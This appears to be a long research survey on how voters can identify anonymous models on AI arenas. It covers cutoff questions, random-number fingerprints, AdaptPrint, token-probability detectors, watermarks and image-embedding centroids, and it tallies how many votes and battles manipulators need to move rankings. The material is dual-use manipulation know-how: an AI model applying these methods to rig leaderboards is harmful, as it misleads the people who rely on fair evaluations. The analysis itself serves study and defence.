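A language model learns about the world mainly from text collected before a certain date, its knowledge cutoff. Questions about dated events can narrow that date down. If a hidden model can't search the web but correctly describes a surprise election result from March 2025, its training data must extend at least that far. That rules out every model released before then. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) points out that the release date is the latest possible cutoff, because a model can't have learned about events after its release.

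A model's failure to recall something is weaker evidence about its training cutoff than a correct answer is. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) asked models about a Chinese hacking contest held every year since 2014. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, was the first model that could list real challenges from it, with about 19 correct titles from 2023. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a much newer model, made its titles up, and an estimate that treated this as a sign of an early cutoff would have been wrong by years.

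A model may also know a recent fact and not mention it. *ViAdminShift* (2026) asked 16 models about places affected by Vietnam's administrative reform of 2025. On one group of questions that gave no date, 12 of the models gave only the outdated facts at least 89% of the time. Most models that knew about the reform would have looked outdated in a test that didn't mention it but up to date in one that did, so a model's cutoff can appear to change with how a voter phrases the question.

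A developer's published cutoff is only a rough guide to how recent a model's knowledge is. The date may cover just the first and largest stage of training, and user feedback collected later may add a little newer information. *Pitfalls* reports that a model's knowledge can extend a few months past the stated date. It can also stop earlier, because the web contains much less text about the last few months than it eventually will.

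A model's effective cutoff is the date at which its knowledge actually ends. *Dated Data* (2024) measured it by checking how well models predicted news articles from each month. Predictions got worse from early 2020, when the last batch of web pages in the models' training data ended. This method needs the probabilities a model assigns to each word, which an arena doesn't show.

*LLMLagBench* (2025) compared the training cutoffs that developers stated, the cutoffs it measured, and the cutoffs that models reported. Claude Sonnet 4 reported April 2024, Anthropic stated January 2025, and the latest boundary in the test was December 2024. Three DeepSeek models, V3-0324, V3.1 and R1-0528, all had a measured boundary of July 2024, so questions about events could not have separated them. But they reported September 2023, October 2023 and July 2024. A model's false answer about its cutoff may identify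 it better than its true cutoff does, which could explain why LLMmap's search kept the question that asks for the cutoff.

Models from different companies share cutoffs too. *Re-Search* (2026) lists July 2025 for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and August 2025 for GPT-5.4, and cites an estimate of July 2025 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. With hundreds of models on Arena, a voter who knew the cutoff month would still have many candidates. Web search removes most of the cutoff's remaining value as a clue, because a model that can look up last week's news appears to have no cutoff.

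None of these studies reports how often the cutoff alone leads to the right model. In August 2026 an anonymous model called Ox Alpha appeared on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. According to *Auditing Anonymous AI Models* (2026), knowledge questions correctly placed it in the GLM family, from the Chinese company Zhipu, but pointed to GLM-5 when the model was the later GLM-5.3-Flash. Technical settings that OpenRouter publishes were a better guide to its identity, but arena voters don't see them.

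### Asking for random numbers

Language models are bad at generating random numbers. They produce some numbers, and some steps from one number to the next, more often than others, and these patterns differ between models. A model's list of numbers can therefore contain clues to which model wrote it, which a truly random list would not.

Meng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *One Sequence Is Enough*, asked 51 models to write 294 whole numbers between 1 and 355 "by first instinct", without tools. The models included recent ones such as GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon. The team collected 5,036 lists from prompts in Chinese, Japanese and English. They trained their method on 70% of the lists, tuned it on 15% and tested it on the remaining 756.

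Their classifier has three parts. The first uses 944 statistics, such as how often each number and each final digit occurs and how large the steps between neighbouring numbers are. The second is a small neural network that processes the list in sequence to detect whether numbers depend on earlier ones. The third combines the two predictions, weighting each by its confidence.

The classifier identified the right model 92.7% of the time from a single list, 96.1% from two lists and 97.1% from four. With only the first 32 numbers of a list, its accuracy was 50%. Always guessing the most common model in the data would have been right about 13% of the time.

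Most of the accuracy comes from the statistics. An ordinary classifier that used them alone got 91.3%, only 11 fewer correct answers out of 756 than the full method. Most of the remaining errors confused models from the same family. A single list identified the right family 97.6% of the time, and with four or five lists every error was within the family. Classifiers did much worse on ordinary prose from related models, although the models and tests were different.

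The result is impressive but may be somewhat optimistic. Meng and colleagues collected the lists through several interfaces and did not control the system prompts or other settings. If one model's lists came mostly through one interface, the classifier could have learned some of the interface's quirks along with the model's. The test wouldn't reveal this, because the training and test lists came from the same collection. Some models also had very few test lists; Gemini 4 Argon had only six.

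*FLIPS* (2026) used sequences of two symbols. Its task was harder because it also had to distinguish differently configured copies of the same model. Meng and colleagues report that its accuracy from a single query was below 70%, with 237 copies to choose from. *Forty Questions* (2026) extends the approach to one-word answers and covers 94 models.

Pasting a request for 294 random numbers into a battle takes seconds and requires no knowledge of the models' politics or training. But the request doesn't look like anything an ordinary visitor would ask, a problem the next method was designed to avoid.

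### AdaptPrint: using the model's own answer

Li, Zhang and Meng (2026) designed *AdaptPrint* to identify models inside services such as shopping assistants and medical chatbots. These services have long system prompts that change how the model writes, and some reject off-topic or suspicious questions. AdaptPrint therefore asks ordinary questions on the service's own subject. A helper model writes each question to call for a fairly fixed line of reasoning, so that the model being tested answers similarly each time.

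The method then compares the hidden model with every candidate model in three ways. First, it asks the candidates the same question and compares the answers. Second, it cuts the hidden model's answer at three points and asks each candidate to continue from each point. Third, it asks the hidden model and the candidates a follow-up question, giving the candidates the hidden model's first answer as part of the conversation. The candidate whose text is most similar overall is the suspect.

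The continuation step gives a candidate model half of a long answer to finish. That half already carries the effects of the hidden system prompt, so the candidate works under conditions similar to the anonymous model's. If the two are the same model, the candidate should be likely to finish the answer in much the same way.

To measure similarity, AdaptPrint takes the average of two scores. One compares the meaning of the texts, and the other counts the short word sequences they share:

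J = sequences found in both texts / sequences found in either text

Suppose two answers contain 100 sequences each and share 60. Together they contain 140 distinct sequences, so J is 60/140, or 0.43. If one answer had 300 sequences and still shared 60, J would drop to 60/340, or 0.18. This penalty for length is why the method did badly on Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, which tends to write long answers.

Li and colleagues tested 12 hidden models under 18 system prompts, choosing from 27 candidates. They identified the right model 56% to 66% of the time with one initial question and 80.6% of the time with three. The right model was among the top three candidates 90.3% of the time. The average cost was about four cents per hidden model.

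In the same test, LLMmap scored 36.6%, far below its original 95.3%. It had to match signatures taken under a plain system prompt to answers given under long and varied ones. It also had to use the signature version, which had scored 81% in the original paper on models it hadn't trained on. ZeroPrint, a method from Shao, Chen and colleagues' *Reading Between the Lines* (2026), scored 48.1%. It replaces words in a question with others of similar meaning and measures how much the answer changes.

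Those comparisons somewhat favour AdaptPrint. When Li and colleagues gave the older methods reference answers collected under many system prompts, and reduced the candidates to 12, LLMmap rose to 57.4% and ZeroPrint to 78.2%, compared with 87.0% for AdaptPrint. AdaptPrint's lead over ZeroPrint fell from 32 percentage points to 9.

For an arena, the most important finding may be that AdaptPrint's questions look normal. Neither of the filters that had flagged LLMmap's questions flagged any of AdaptPrint's 48. But each initial question needs a follow-up, so the three-question version takes six prompts per battle. The manipulator must also query every candidate model five times for each initial question. Covering all 427 models on Arena's text leaderboard would take more than 6,000 queries for the three-question version, so a manipulator would have to limit the test to a short list of likely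 models.

The hidden model may not be on a short list of candidates. AdaptPrint therefore names no model when the top two candidates are too close. *CAPTA* (2026), which identifies the models behind AI agents, was tested with 20 known and 5 unknown models. It recognised unknown models as unknown 89.9% of the time and identified known models correctly 94.7% of the time. A stricter setting caught more of the unknown models but also rejected more of the known ones. On an arena, a manipulator could at least use an "unknown" result to decide when not to vote.

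### What only a model's owner can use

A company that wants to promote its own model doesn't need these tricks if the model runs on its own servers, because it can log every answer. Its staff could then start a battle and search the log for the two answers. A match on several hundred words would almost certainly identify the exact version. Huang and colleagues point out this possibility but did not test it. A developer whose open model runs on someone else's computers couldn't use this method, because it would have no log to search.

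Owners can also calculate how likely their model was to write a given answer. Zhao, Rush and Goyal (2024) built a detector on this principle in *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots*. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, after giving every possible next token a probability. The detector runs the arena's answer through the target model and, for each token, finds the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a set share of the total. It then checks whether the actual token is in that group. If enough of the answer's tokens are, the detector attributes the answer to the target model.

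Zhao and colleagues tested this on recorded Arena answers, with three open models as targets:

| Target model | Own answers recognised | Other models' answers correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 91.1% | 88.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 100% | 89.9% |
| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 91.3% | 86.7% |

Longer answers were easier to recognise, so a manipulator can improve detection by asking for long ones. As with InterPol, false alarms are a bigger problem than they appear from the table, because most battles don't include the target. If the detector wrongly accepts 12% of other models' answers and there are 100 equally common models, more than nine in ten alarms would be false.

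The detector's alarms are much more likely to be correct for a new model, because Arena shows new models more often. When Zhao and colleagues sent 100 prompts to Arena in October 2024, two unreleased Yi-Lightning models each wrote 10% of the answers. A model with that share appears in roughly a fifth of battles, and about half of the detector's alarms would be correct.

Watermarking could remove most of these errors. A watermark is a hidden statistical pattern that the developer adds as the model writes. In the best-known scheme, published by Kirchenbauer and colleagues in 2023, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" one. The lists change at every step, and the model slightly favours green tokens. Readers don't notice, but anyone with the key can recreate the lists and count. If a fraction γ of the vocabulary is green, an ordinary text of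 T tokens should contain about γT green ones. The detector measures how far the actual number G is above that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

For example, if half of the vocabulary is green, a 200-token text should contain about 100 green tokens. If it contains 140, then z = 40 / √50, or about 5.7. A z that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred million texts. A 20-token answer with the same share of green tokens would have a z of only 1.8, so short answers are hard to attribute with this method too.

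Fingerprints arise on their own, and outsiders can look for them in any model. A watermark is different because the model's owner has to set it up before the model writes the answer. Huang and colleagues say that watermarking could bring detection to 100%, but that outsiders rarely know the details needed to detect another company's watermark. An owner could instead train a model to respond in a recognisable way to secret prompts.

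Nobody has yet shown that watermarks can identify models on an arena. Min and colleagues describe Zhao and colleagues' attack as identifying models by "watermarking/attribution techniques", but the detector that Zhao and colleagues tested used token probabilities. Their paper mentions watermarks in one sentence, as a way to make the detector more accurate. Huang and colleagues did not test watermarks either. A watermark would add little for a company that already logs its model's answers, except for copies of the model that run on other people's servers.

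## Experiments: telling image models apart

Some arenas rank models that make images from a written description. Battles work as they do for text, except that visitors to most of these sites can't write the prompt, so they can't ask a model its name or request random numbers. But the site displays the prompt, so anyone can give it to the public models on the leaderboard and check which one produces a similar image.

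In *Identifying Models Behind Text-to-Image Leaderboards*, Naseh, Peng and colleagues (2026) automated this comparison. Their method picked the right model out of 22 about 91% of the time.

### The nearest-centroid method

The method uses an image encoder, a program that turns an image into a long list of numbers called an embedding. Images with similar content and style get similar numbers, so an embedding works like a position on a map, and the distance between two positions shows how different the images are. To identify the model behind an image, an attacker would do the following:

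1. Give the displayed prompt to every candidate model and generate k reference images with each.
2. Turn each reference image into an embedding, e.
3. Average each model's embeddings, number by number. The result is the model's centroid, the centre of its images for that prompt: c = (e_1 + e_2 + … + e_k) / k
4. Turn the unknown image into an embedding, e*, and measure its distance to every centroid. The distance is the square root of the summed squared differences between the two lists, written ‖e* − c‖.
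5. Name the model with the nearest centroid.

Suppose each embedding had only two numbers. Model A's three reference images are at (2, 1), (4, 1) and (3, 4), so its centroid is (3, 2). Model B's centroid is (6, 6). An unknown image at (3.5, 2.5) is 0.7 from A's centroid and 4.3 from B's, so the method picks A. Real embeddings are much longer, but the calculation is the same. The attacker doesn't have to train anything, because the encoder already exists.

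### How well it works

Naseh and colleagues took 280 prompts from the image leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. They generated 30 images per prompt with each of 22 models from eight developers, including GPT-Image-1, Midjourney v6, Qwen-Image and several versions of Stable Diffusion and FLUX. That makes 280 × 22 × 30 = 184,800 images, but the abstracts of both the paper and its conference version, *When Anonymity Breaks*, give a total of 150,000. That figure is probably left over from an earlier study, Naseh, Suri and colleagues' *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures* (2025), which used 19 models and so about 160,000 images.

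The team compared the centroids with three trained classifiers and two older fingerprinting methods:

| Method | Correct, out of 22 models | Right model among the top three |
|---|---|---|
| Nearest centroid | 90.9% | 97.5% |
| Neural network trained on images | 54.9% | 72.9% |
| Neural network trained on image embeddings | 43.0% | 63.4% |
| Neural network trained on image and prompt embeddings | 42.5% | 65.5% |
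| Fingerprint from image noise | 24.4% | 36.5% |
| Fingerprint from fine detail | 11.8% | 28.4% |

Random guessing would be right 4.5% of the time. The two fingerprinting methods date from 2019 and 2020, when image generators worked differently. One averages the faint noise in a model's images, and the other measures how quickly an image's finest detail fades.

The trained classifiers had a harder task than the centroid method. They learned from 2,000 images per model but were tested on new prompts, while the centroid method uses 30 images made from the same prompt as the image being identified. Text classifiers showed a similar gap between familiar and new prompts. The comparison is still fair for an attacker, who can copy the displayed prompt.

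Ten reference images per model worked almost as well as 30. Five gave about 85% accuracy, and one gave 62%. Accuracy also depended somewhat on the encoder. It was 84% with OpenAI's older CLIP encoder and 88% to 91% with the three newer ones.

The method can also tell apart closely related models. In the 2025 study, Naseh and colleagues found that it confused the medium and large versions of Stable Diffusion 3.5 about 3% of the time, and two versions of FLUX.1 about 4% of the time. Text classifiers did much worse at distinguishing different sizes of the same language model.

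### Why images may be easier to attribute than text

One test prompt asked for an impressionistic painting of a busy city street in the rain, with bright umbrellas in the crowd. It left open the viewpoint, colours, brushwork and number of people. These details tend to vary much less between images from the same model than between images from different models. The 62% result from a single reference image is good evidence for this, because one image would be a poor guide to a model whose pictures varied widely.

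An experiment on captions gives some indirect evidence that an image generator keeps its own style even when the wording of its prompts changes. Tao, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Idiosyncrasies in Multimodal Models*, had three language models describe the same pictures, then gave the descriptions to an image generator. A classifier could tell from the text which model had written a description more than 99% of the time. Another classifier, working from the generated images, was right only about 50% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. Most of the differences between the descriptions therefore didn't carry over into the images.

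Naseh and colleagues say that image models are significantly easier to identify than text models. This is plausible, but they did not test their method on text, and existing results don't settle the question. Without reference images for the prompt, their best classifier was 55% accurate on 22 image models, while Min and colleagues' text classifier was 79% accurate on 25 language models with questions it had not seen. AdaptPrint, which does ask every candidate the same question, was less accurate than the centroid method, but hidden system prompts made its task harder. The advantage of images therefore seems to come from how consistently a model responds to the same prompt. Style that persists across prompts may even be easier to detect in text.

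### Looking for a single model

An attacker who wants to promote one model only needs to know whether an image came from that model. When the attacker can query all 22 models, the reported accuracy for this yes-or-no question is 99.2%. This is the same result as the 91% accuracy for naming the exact model, counted differently. Each misidentified image produces two wrong yes-or-no answers, one for the model that made it and one for the model wrongly named, and correct answers for the other 20. With 9.1% of images misidentified, the error rate is 2 × 9.1% / 22, or 0.8%.

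Identification is harder when the attacker can query only the target model. The attacker then has no other centroids to compare with and needs a cut-off distance from the target's centroid. Naseh and colleagues chose a cut-off that included 80% of the target's own reference images, and attributed any unknown image within it to the target. This detected 65% of the target's images and wrongly accepted 6% of the others.

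As with the text detectors, most alarms would be false because most images come from other models. If the target made one image in 22, only about a third of alarms would be correct. A stricter cut-off that wrongly flags 1% of other models' images would raise that share to nearly two-thirds but detect only 37% of the target's images.

The rates behind these averages vary widely between models. At the strict setting, the detector found 97% of the images by SDXL Turbo, a fast version of Stable Diffusion, and 92% of those by GPT-Image-1, but only 9% of those by Qwen-Image. A company whose model has a very distinctive look could reliably recognise that model without paying for any images from competitors.

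The target-only version can also identify an unreleased model under a code name, but only the model's developer can use it this way, because outsiders can't generate the reference images.

### Which prompts reveal the most

Some prompts separate the models better than others, and Naseh and colleagues devised a score to measure this. For every image made from a prompt, they find the most similar image in the whole set, including those by other models. If both images come from the same model, the first one counts as correctly grouped. A model is "separable" on that prompt if the correctly grouped share of its images exceeds a chosen threshold. The prompt's distinguishability score is then

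D = number of separable models / number of models

For example, if 18 of the 22 models pass the threshold, D is 0.82. The 2025 study includes a prompt with a score of 1, where each model's images form a separate group, and one with a score of 0.21, where most groups overlap.

Accuracy was higher for prompts with higher scores. On 30 prompts with a score of 1, the method identified every image correctly. This result is nearly circular, because a prompt gets a perfect score only if the models' images already group neatly. A better test in the 2025 study used newly generated images for five such prompts, and accuracy was still about 99%. On a site that lets visitors write their own prompts, an attacker could prepare a few high-scoring prompts and use them repeatedly.

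To find out which subjects best distinguish the models, the researchers sorted about two million Midjourney users' prompts into 920 groups and generated images for 15 prompts from each group with 11 models. The models were easiest to tell apart on prompts that call for a definite style, such as an oil painting or an anime portrait, and hardest on generic ones, such as a landscape, a city street or a logo. Naming a style helps even though it gives the models less freedom, perhaps because each model renders an oil painting in its own consistent way, whereas "landscape" lets even a single model produce very different pictures.

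### Cost and conditions on a real site

Naseh and colleagues put the total cost of one image from each commercial model at $1.08, so five reference images per model cost $5.40. Both images in a battle come from the same prompt, so the attacker needs only one set of references. If a site reuses its prompts, the attacker pays only once for each, or about $1,500 for all 280. Prices for the top models have since risen. The three highest-ranked models on Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard*, all from OpenAI, cost 21 cents per image, so five images from each would alone cost more than $3.

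Two of these three, both versions of GPT Image 2.5, came out in September 2026, months after the experiment, so the results for GPT-Image-1 and Midjourney v6 may not apply to such new models. If developers all move toward what voters like, their images could become more alike. The team also generated the test images itself, using the leaderboard's published settings where it could, and a site that compresses or resizes images differently might be somewhat harder to attack. Its tests of deliberate changes to the images are described below with the other defences.

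When Artificial Analysis launched its image leaderboard, it based the scores on more than 45,000 preferences from its public arena. It now uses blind votes by "validated private evaluators", according to its *Image Generation Benchmarking Methodology*. Visitors who recognise a model there can therefore no longer affect its score by voting, though the method would still work on sites that count public votes.

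### Video and speech

Research on identifying video models comes mostly from forensics, where investigators want to trace a fake clip to the program that made it. Kundu, Mohanty and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, trained a neural network to distinguish 19 video generators from one another and from real footage. It was right 97% of the time after training on about 1.6 million labelled clips, and 95% of the time with source labels for only 0.5% of them. Accuracy was lower for OpenAI's Sora, at 60% and 73%, but those percentages are consistent with a test set of only 15 Sora clips, which would be too few for a reliable estimate.

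*Retrieval-Driven Training-Free AI-Generated Video Attribution* (Cheng, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a method closer to the centroid method. It filters each clip to bring out small flaws, such as Pika's unnatural flicker in background colours, then finds the most similar clip in a reference collection. With eight generators plus real footage, accuracy was 84.6% with 100 reference clips per source, 68.0% with ten and 32.8% with one. Heavy compression lowered the 100-clip accuracy to 71.1%. Unlike in the image experiment, the reference clips were not made to match each unknown clip's prompt, so an attacker on an arena, who could match them, might do better. Adding a generator requires only some of its clips, so this method could in principle recognise a code-named model, such as the video model HappyHorse, from clips that voters had saved earlier.

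Neither study used battles from an arena, although video arenas are already large. The text-to-video leaderboard of Arena (2026) had 246,783 votes on 37 models by March 6, 2026. Artificial Analysis doesn't count public votes towards its video scores either, according to its *Video Generation Benchmarking Methodology*.

Forensic researchers call identifying the system behind synthetic speech "source tracing" (*Synthetic Speech Attribution via Prototypical Networks*, 2026). According to *Anchoring the Unknown* (2026), most existing methods choose from a fixed list of known systems, so they become less useful as new ones appear. Suri, Chaudhari and colleagues simulated a speech arena in *Exploiting Leaderboards for Large-Scale Distribution of Malicious Models* (2025). They recognised one speech model among 13 without error, but they had altered that model to make it recognisable, so the result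 is little evidence about whether ordinary speech models can be identified.

On a real speech arena, a listener might be able to identify models by ear, without a detector. Artificial Analysis' *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes an arena where each model uses its developer's own voices, and it lists those voices publicly. Someone who knows a company's voices could recognise them. The site also generates each clip once and reuses it, so a listener who has seen the model's name after one vote could recognise the same clip later. In a second arena, all the models imitate the same recorded speakers, so knowing a company's voices wouldn't help. Most of the published ratings come from a paid panel whose members never see the models' names, which leaves public voters less influence over the ranking.

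## Simulations: how many votes it takes to move a ranking

Recognising a model helps a manipulator only if the votes that follow change the ranking. Researchers have tested this by adding a simulated manipulator's votes to those Arena has published, recalculating the scores and measuring how far the target model moved. A few hundred to a few thousand added votes often moved a model several places, but finding the right battles to vote in could take hundreds of thousands of attempts.

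### Voting only when the target appears

In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, Huang, Nasr and colleagues started their simulation with 1,670,250 votes by 477,322 people. The simulated manipulator starts battles between randomly drawn models and runs a detector on both answers. If the detector finds the target model, the manipulator votes for it. Otherwise, the manipulator leaves without voting. The researchers assumed the detector was right 95% of the time, about the accuracy their word-count classifiers had achieved on prepared prompts. They recalculated all the scores after every 1,000 battles.

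Moving Claude 3.5 Sonnet from fifth place to first took 3,127 votes, but the manipulator had to start 206,000 battles to cast them. In the table, "interactions" means all battles started, including those without a vote. To move a model down, the manipulator votes against it.

| Target model | Move | Votes | Interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
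| ChatGPT-4o | 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | 3rd to 5th | 3,756 | 237,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |
| LLaMA 13B | 129th to 79th | 1,304 | 85,000 |

A model that already has many votes is harder to move, because each new vote is a smaller share of its total. Pushing GPT-4o, which had 77,509 votes, down two places took nearly three times as many new votes as lifting LLaMA 13B, which had 2,443, by 50 places. The number of votes needed also depends on the gaps between neighbouring models. Claude needed 322 votes to pass the model just above it but 2,367 to pass the next one as well.

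The attack takes so many interactions because models are drawn at random. The data covered 129 models and each battle uses two, so a given model appears in 2/129 of battles, or about 1.5%. At that rate, it takes about 200,000 battles for the target to appear 3,127 times. One person starting a battle every 30 seconds would need 72 days without a break to reach 206,000, so an attack on this scale would take either a bot or a lot of people.

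### What happened to the false alarms

The vote counts look too low for a detector that is wrong 5% of the time. Most of its alarms would be false, as in the earlier example with 100 models, because the target is usually not in the battle. With 129 models, it would raise a false alarm in nearly 10% of battles, and only about one in eight alarms would be correct.

If the manipulator acted on every alarm, 206,000 interactions would produce about 3,000 correct votes and 20,000 mistaken ones, but Huang, Nasr and colleagues report only 3,127 votes in total. Their test of a weaker detector, with 90% accuracy, has the same gap. Lifting LLaMA 13B by 50 places took 100,000 interactions and 1,383 votes, but such a detector should raise nearly 19,000 false alarms over that many interactions. The simulation apparently doesn't count false alarms as votes, even though the paper gives a false-alarm rate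 of 5%.

Including false alarms probably wouldn't change the number of interactions much. In another version of the simulation, the manipulator voted at random whenever the detector didn't find the target. This adds far more misdirected votes than false alarms would, yet Claude reached first place after 192,000 interactions instead of 206,000. Random votes favour no model, and they bring the ratings of strong and weak models closer together, which may help a target ranked below the leaders.

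The mistaken votes would make the manipulator easier to notice, though, because a site would have about 23,000 suspicious votes to examine instead of 3,000, and many of them would be for the worse answer.

### Voting on every battle

Min and colleagues voted in every battle, which avoided the long wait for the target model to appear. Arena calculates all the scores together, so a vote between two other models can also raise or lower the target's score. To use this, the manipulator has to identify both models in a battle and work out which vote would help the target most.

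The researchers tested two ways of choosing the vote. If the manipulator has a copy of the recorded votes, a program can try all four options (a win for either model, a tie or no vote) and recalculate the scores each time. It keeps the option that most improves the target's score relative to the model one place above it.

If only the public scores are available, the program estimates the effect with the update rule used for chess ratings:

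new score of A = old score of A + μ × (result − expected result)

The result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. The expected result is A's chance of winning according to the current scores, and μ sets the size of the change. B's score changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The program then picks the vote that would give the target the best average chance against A and B. Since a few points change the chance of winning most when two models are evenly matched, this usually means voting against whichever of the two is closer to the target in score.

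Min and colleagues tried this on about 1.7 million recorded votes. Their six target models, which included Llama 2 13B and Vicuna 7B, ranked 92nd on average. The table shows how many places the target models gained on average if the manipulator identified every model correctly.

| Strategy | 5,000 interactions | 20,000 interactions | 50,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote for the target, otherwise leave | 1 | 5 | 13 |
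| Vote for the target, otherwise vote at random | 0 | 3 | 13 |
| Vote on every battle, using recorded votes | 5 | 10 | 22 |
| Vote on every battle, using public scores | 5 | 10 | 21 |

The paper's "votes" include battles that the manipulator leaves without voting, so they correspond to the interactions in the earlier simulation. The distinction changes how efficient the method looks. In 20,000 interactions, someone who votes only for the target casts about 310 votes and gains five places. Voting on every battle gains ten places with about 65 times as many votes, so it saves time but leaves a much larger trail.

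The method also works, though less well, when many identifications fail. When the manipulator couldn't identify the models in 10% of battles, the gain from 20,000 interactions fell from ten places to eight. At 50%, it fell to four places with recorded votes and six with public scores. Voting only for the target gained two places at that failure rate, down from five. In another test, the target never appeared, but voting on the other models' battles still raised it five or six places. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gains by at most two places.

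Those failures were battles with no identification, but a real classifier also names the wrong model sometimes. Min and colleagues tested this on a smaller leaderboard, with 25 models and about 23,000 votes, using their own classifier, which named the right model 79% of the time. When the manipulator voted on every battle, four targets gained about five places on average with access to the recorded votes and about three with public scores only. A manipulator who always recognised the target but voted only for it raised it by fewer than two places. Voting on every battle was therefore still more effective, even with an imperfect classifier. However, with only 25 models, each one appears in 8% of battles, and it would appear much less often on a large site.

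Models near the top barely moved. The 22 models that Huang, Nasr and colleagues had studied gained an average of two places from 20,000 interactions with the new method, and one place with target-only voting. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from fifth to fourth, and GPT-4o mini stayed fourth. One version of GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12th to fifth with one way of choosing votes and didn't move with the other. The paper's abstract says the method can improve rankings with "only hundreds of new votes", but its results for the leading models don't support such a low number.

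### Voting against the leaders

Cho and Kim, who built the InterPol detector, simulated a strategy between these two. Their manipulator votes for the target when it appears, votes against any of the three top-ranked models, and otherwise leaves without voting. This takes four detectors instead of a detector for every model on the site. The three rivals stay the same even after the ranking changes.

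They used about 140,000 Arena votes from a dataset released in July 2025. One of their targets was OpenAI's o3, which was in fifth place. Reaching first place took 45,800 interactions when the manipulator voted only for o3, and 22,200 when the manipulator also voted against the leaders. For second place, the number fell from 16,800 to 2,000. Voting against the leaders helps because a rival's fall closes the gap as well as o3's rise does, and one of the four models above o3 appears much more often than o3 itself. As in the simulation by Min and colleagues, this strategy took fewer interactions but more votes, 3,066 instead of 1,618 for first place.

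Even the target-only figure is far below the 206,000 interactions needed to move Claude from fifth to first. This dataset is about a twelfth the size of the one used for Claude, so each added vote has more weight. It also has fewer models, and o3's share of the battles was more than twice Claude's.

Cho and Kim then compared detectors, with the manipulator voting against the leaders each time. The table shows how many interactions were needed to reach first place.

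| Detector | o3, from 5th | DeepSeek-V3-0324, from 15th | Llama 4 Scout, from 45th |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length in characters | 26,400 | 76,900 | 109,100 |
| Answer length in words | 22,200 | 78,400 | 99,300 |
| Word counts | 22,200 | 69,500 | 85,200 |
| InterPol | 22,200 | 59,600 | 64,700 |

For o3, counting the words in each answer worked as well as InterPol. A better detector helped more with lower-ranked models, and reduced the interactions needed by up to 41% for Llama 4 Scout.

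The comparison probably makes the weak detectors look better than they are, at least in how many votes they waste, because this simulation also seems to leave out false alarms. With o3 as the target, the manipulator cast 2,137 votes using answer length in words and 3,066 using InterPol. Answer length is wrong about a third of the time, so it should raise many more false alarms and produce more votes than InterPol. Instead, each detector's vote count is about 14.5% of the interactions multiplied by its average accuracy. That percentage is probably the share of battles containing the target or one of the three rivals.

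### Why votes on other models matter: the Borda count

*Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) relates these weaknesses to the Borda count, an older voting system. Each voter ranks all the candidates, and a candidate's score is the number of candidates ranked below it, added up over all voters.

Arena's voters never rank all the models, but the Bradley-Terry model has a similar effect. It finds the scores at which every model's expected number of wins equals its actual number:

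wins of A = sum over all opponents B of (battles between A and B) × P(A beats B)

If every pair of models has met equally often, a model with a higher score always has more expected wins, so ranking by score gives the same order as ranking by total wins. A model's wins reflect how many other models people prefer it to, which is what the Borda count measures. Real arenas don't pair models evenly, so the two rankings won't match exactly, but Fleisig and colleagues expected them to share the same weaknesses.

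An extra candidate can change the winner of a Borda count, which is a well-known weakness of the method. Suppose ten people vote on A and B. Four prefer A and six prefer B, so B wins by six points to four. Someone then nominates C. A's four supporters rank C between A and B, while B's six supporters rank C last. A now gets two points from each of its four supporters and one from each of the other six, or 14 in total. B gets two points from each of its six supporters and nothing from the rest, or 12 in total, so A wins even though no voter has changed their preference between A and B.

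Voters can also exploit the system by ranking a strong rival below candidates they like less. Similarly, an arena voter can choose a weak model over a strong one to lower the strong one's ranking.

Fleisig and colleagues tested five attacks on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Their table of attacks includes which models the manipulator has to recognise:

| Attack | Largest gain | Models to identify |
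|---|---|---|
| Vote on every battle, recalculating the scores | 20 places | All |
| Vote for the target, otherwise for the weaker model | 15 places | Target only |
| Add copies of another model | 15 places | None |
| Choose prompts that suit the target | 15 places | None |
| Add copies and choose prompts | 45 places | None |

The largest gains are not typical, and the first two attacks could use up to 10,000 votes, a tenth of the dataset. The first is essentially the method of Min and colleagues. The second is much simpler, because the manipulator votes for the target if it is in the battle and otherwise votes for whichever answer seems worse. The manipulator doesn't need to know which models wrote the other answers or recalculate anything.

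Voting for worse answers pulls all the scores closer together, which makes it easier for the target to overtake the models above it. This simple rule put 15 models into the top five, compared with eight for the recalculating method, although its largest gain was smaller. The rule depends on recognising the target reliably, because a manipulator who misses a good answer from the target will vote against it. The main results assume that this never happens.

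### Adding copies of other models

Blinding does not protect against someone who changes which models are on the leaderboard. For each target model, Fleisig and colleagues looked for the model whose copies would help the target most. They then added as many as ten copies, each with the same wins and losses as the original. A model is useful to copy if it usually loses to the target but beats the target's rivals.

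In the best case, the target rose from 19th place to fourth. Most gains were between one and seven places, and the average was 2.7. Ordinary visitors cast all the votes in this attack. The hard part is getting ten near-identical models onto the site. Only someone who can submit models could try it, and the site's operators would have a good chance of noticing.

Models can affect each other's ranks in this way without anyone intending it. When the researchers removed a whole family of models from the data, the order of the remaining ones changed, and individual models moved by up to four places. Removing the Claude models had the largest effect, probably because Claude 3.5 Sonnet had taken part in the most battles. Some of the movement came from having less data, since removing the same number of random battles also moved models. But for 38% of the models, including or excluding a single other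 model made a bigger difference than removing random battles could.

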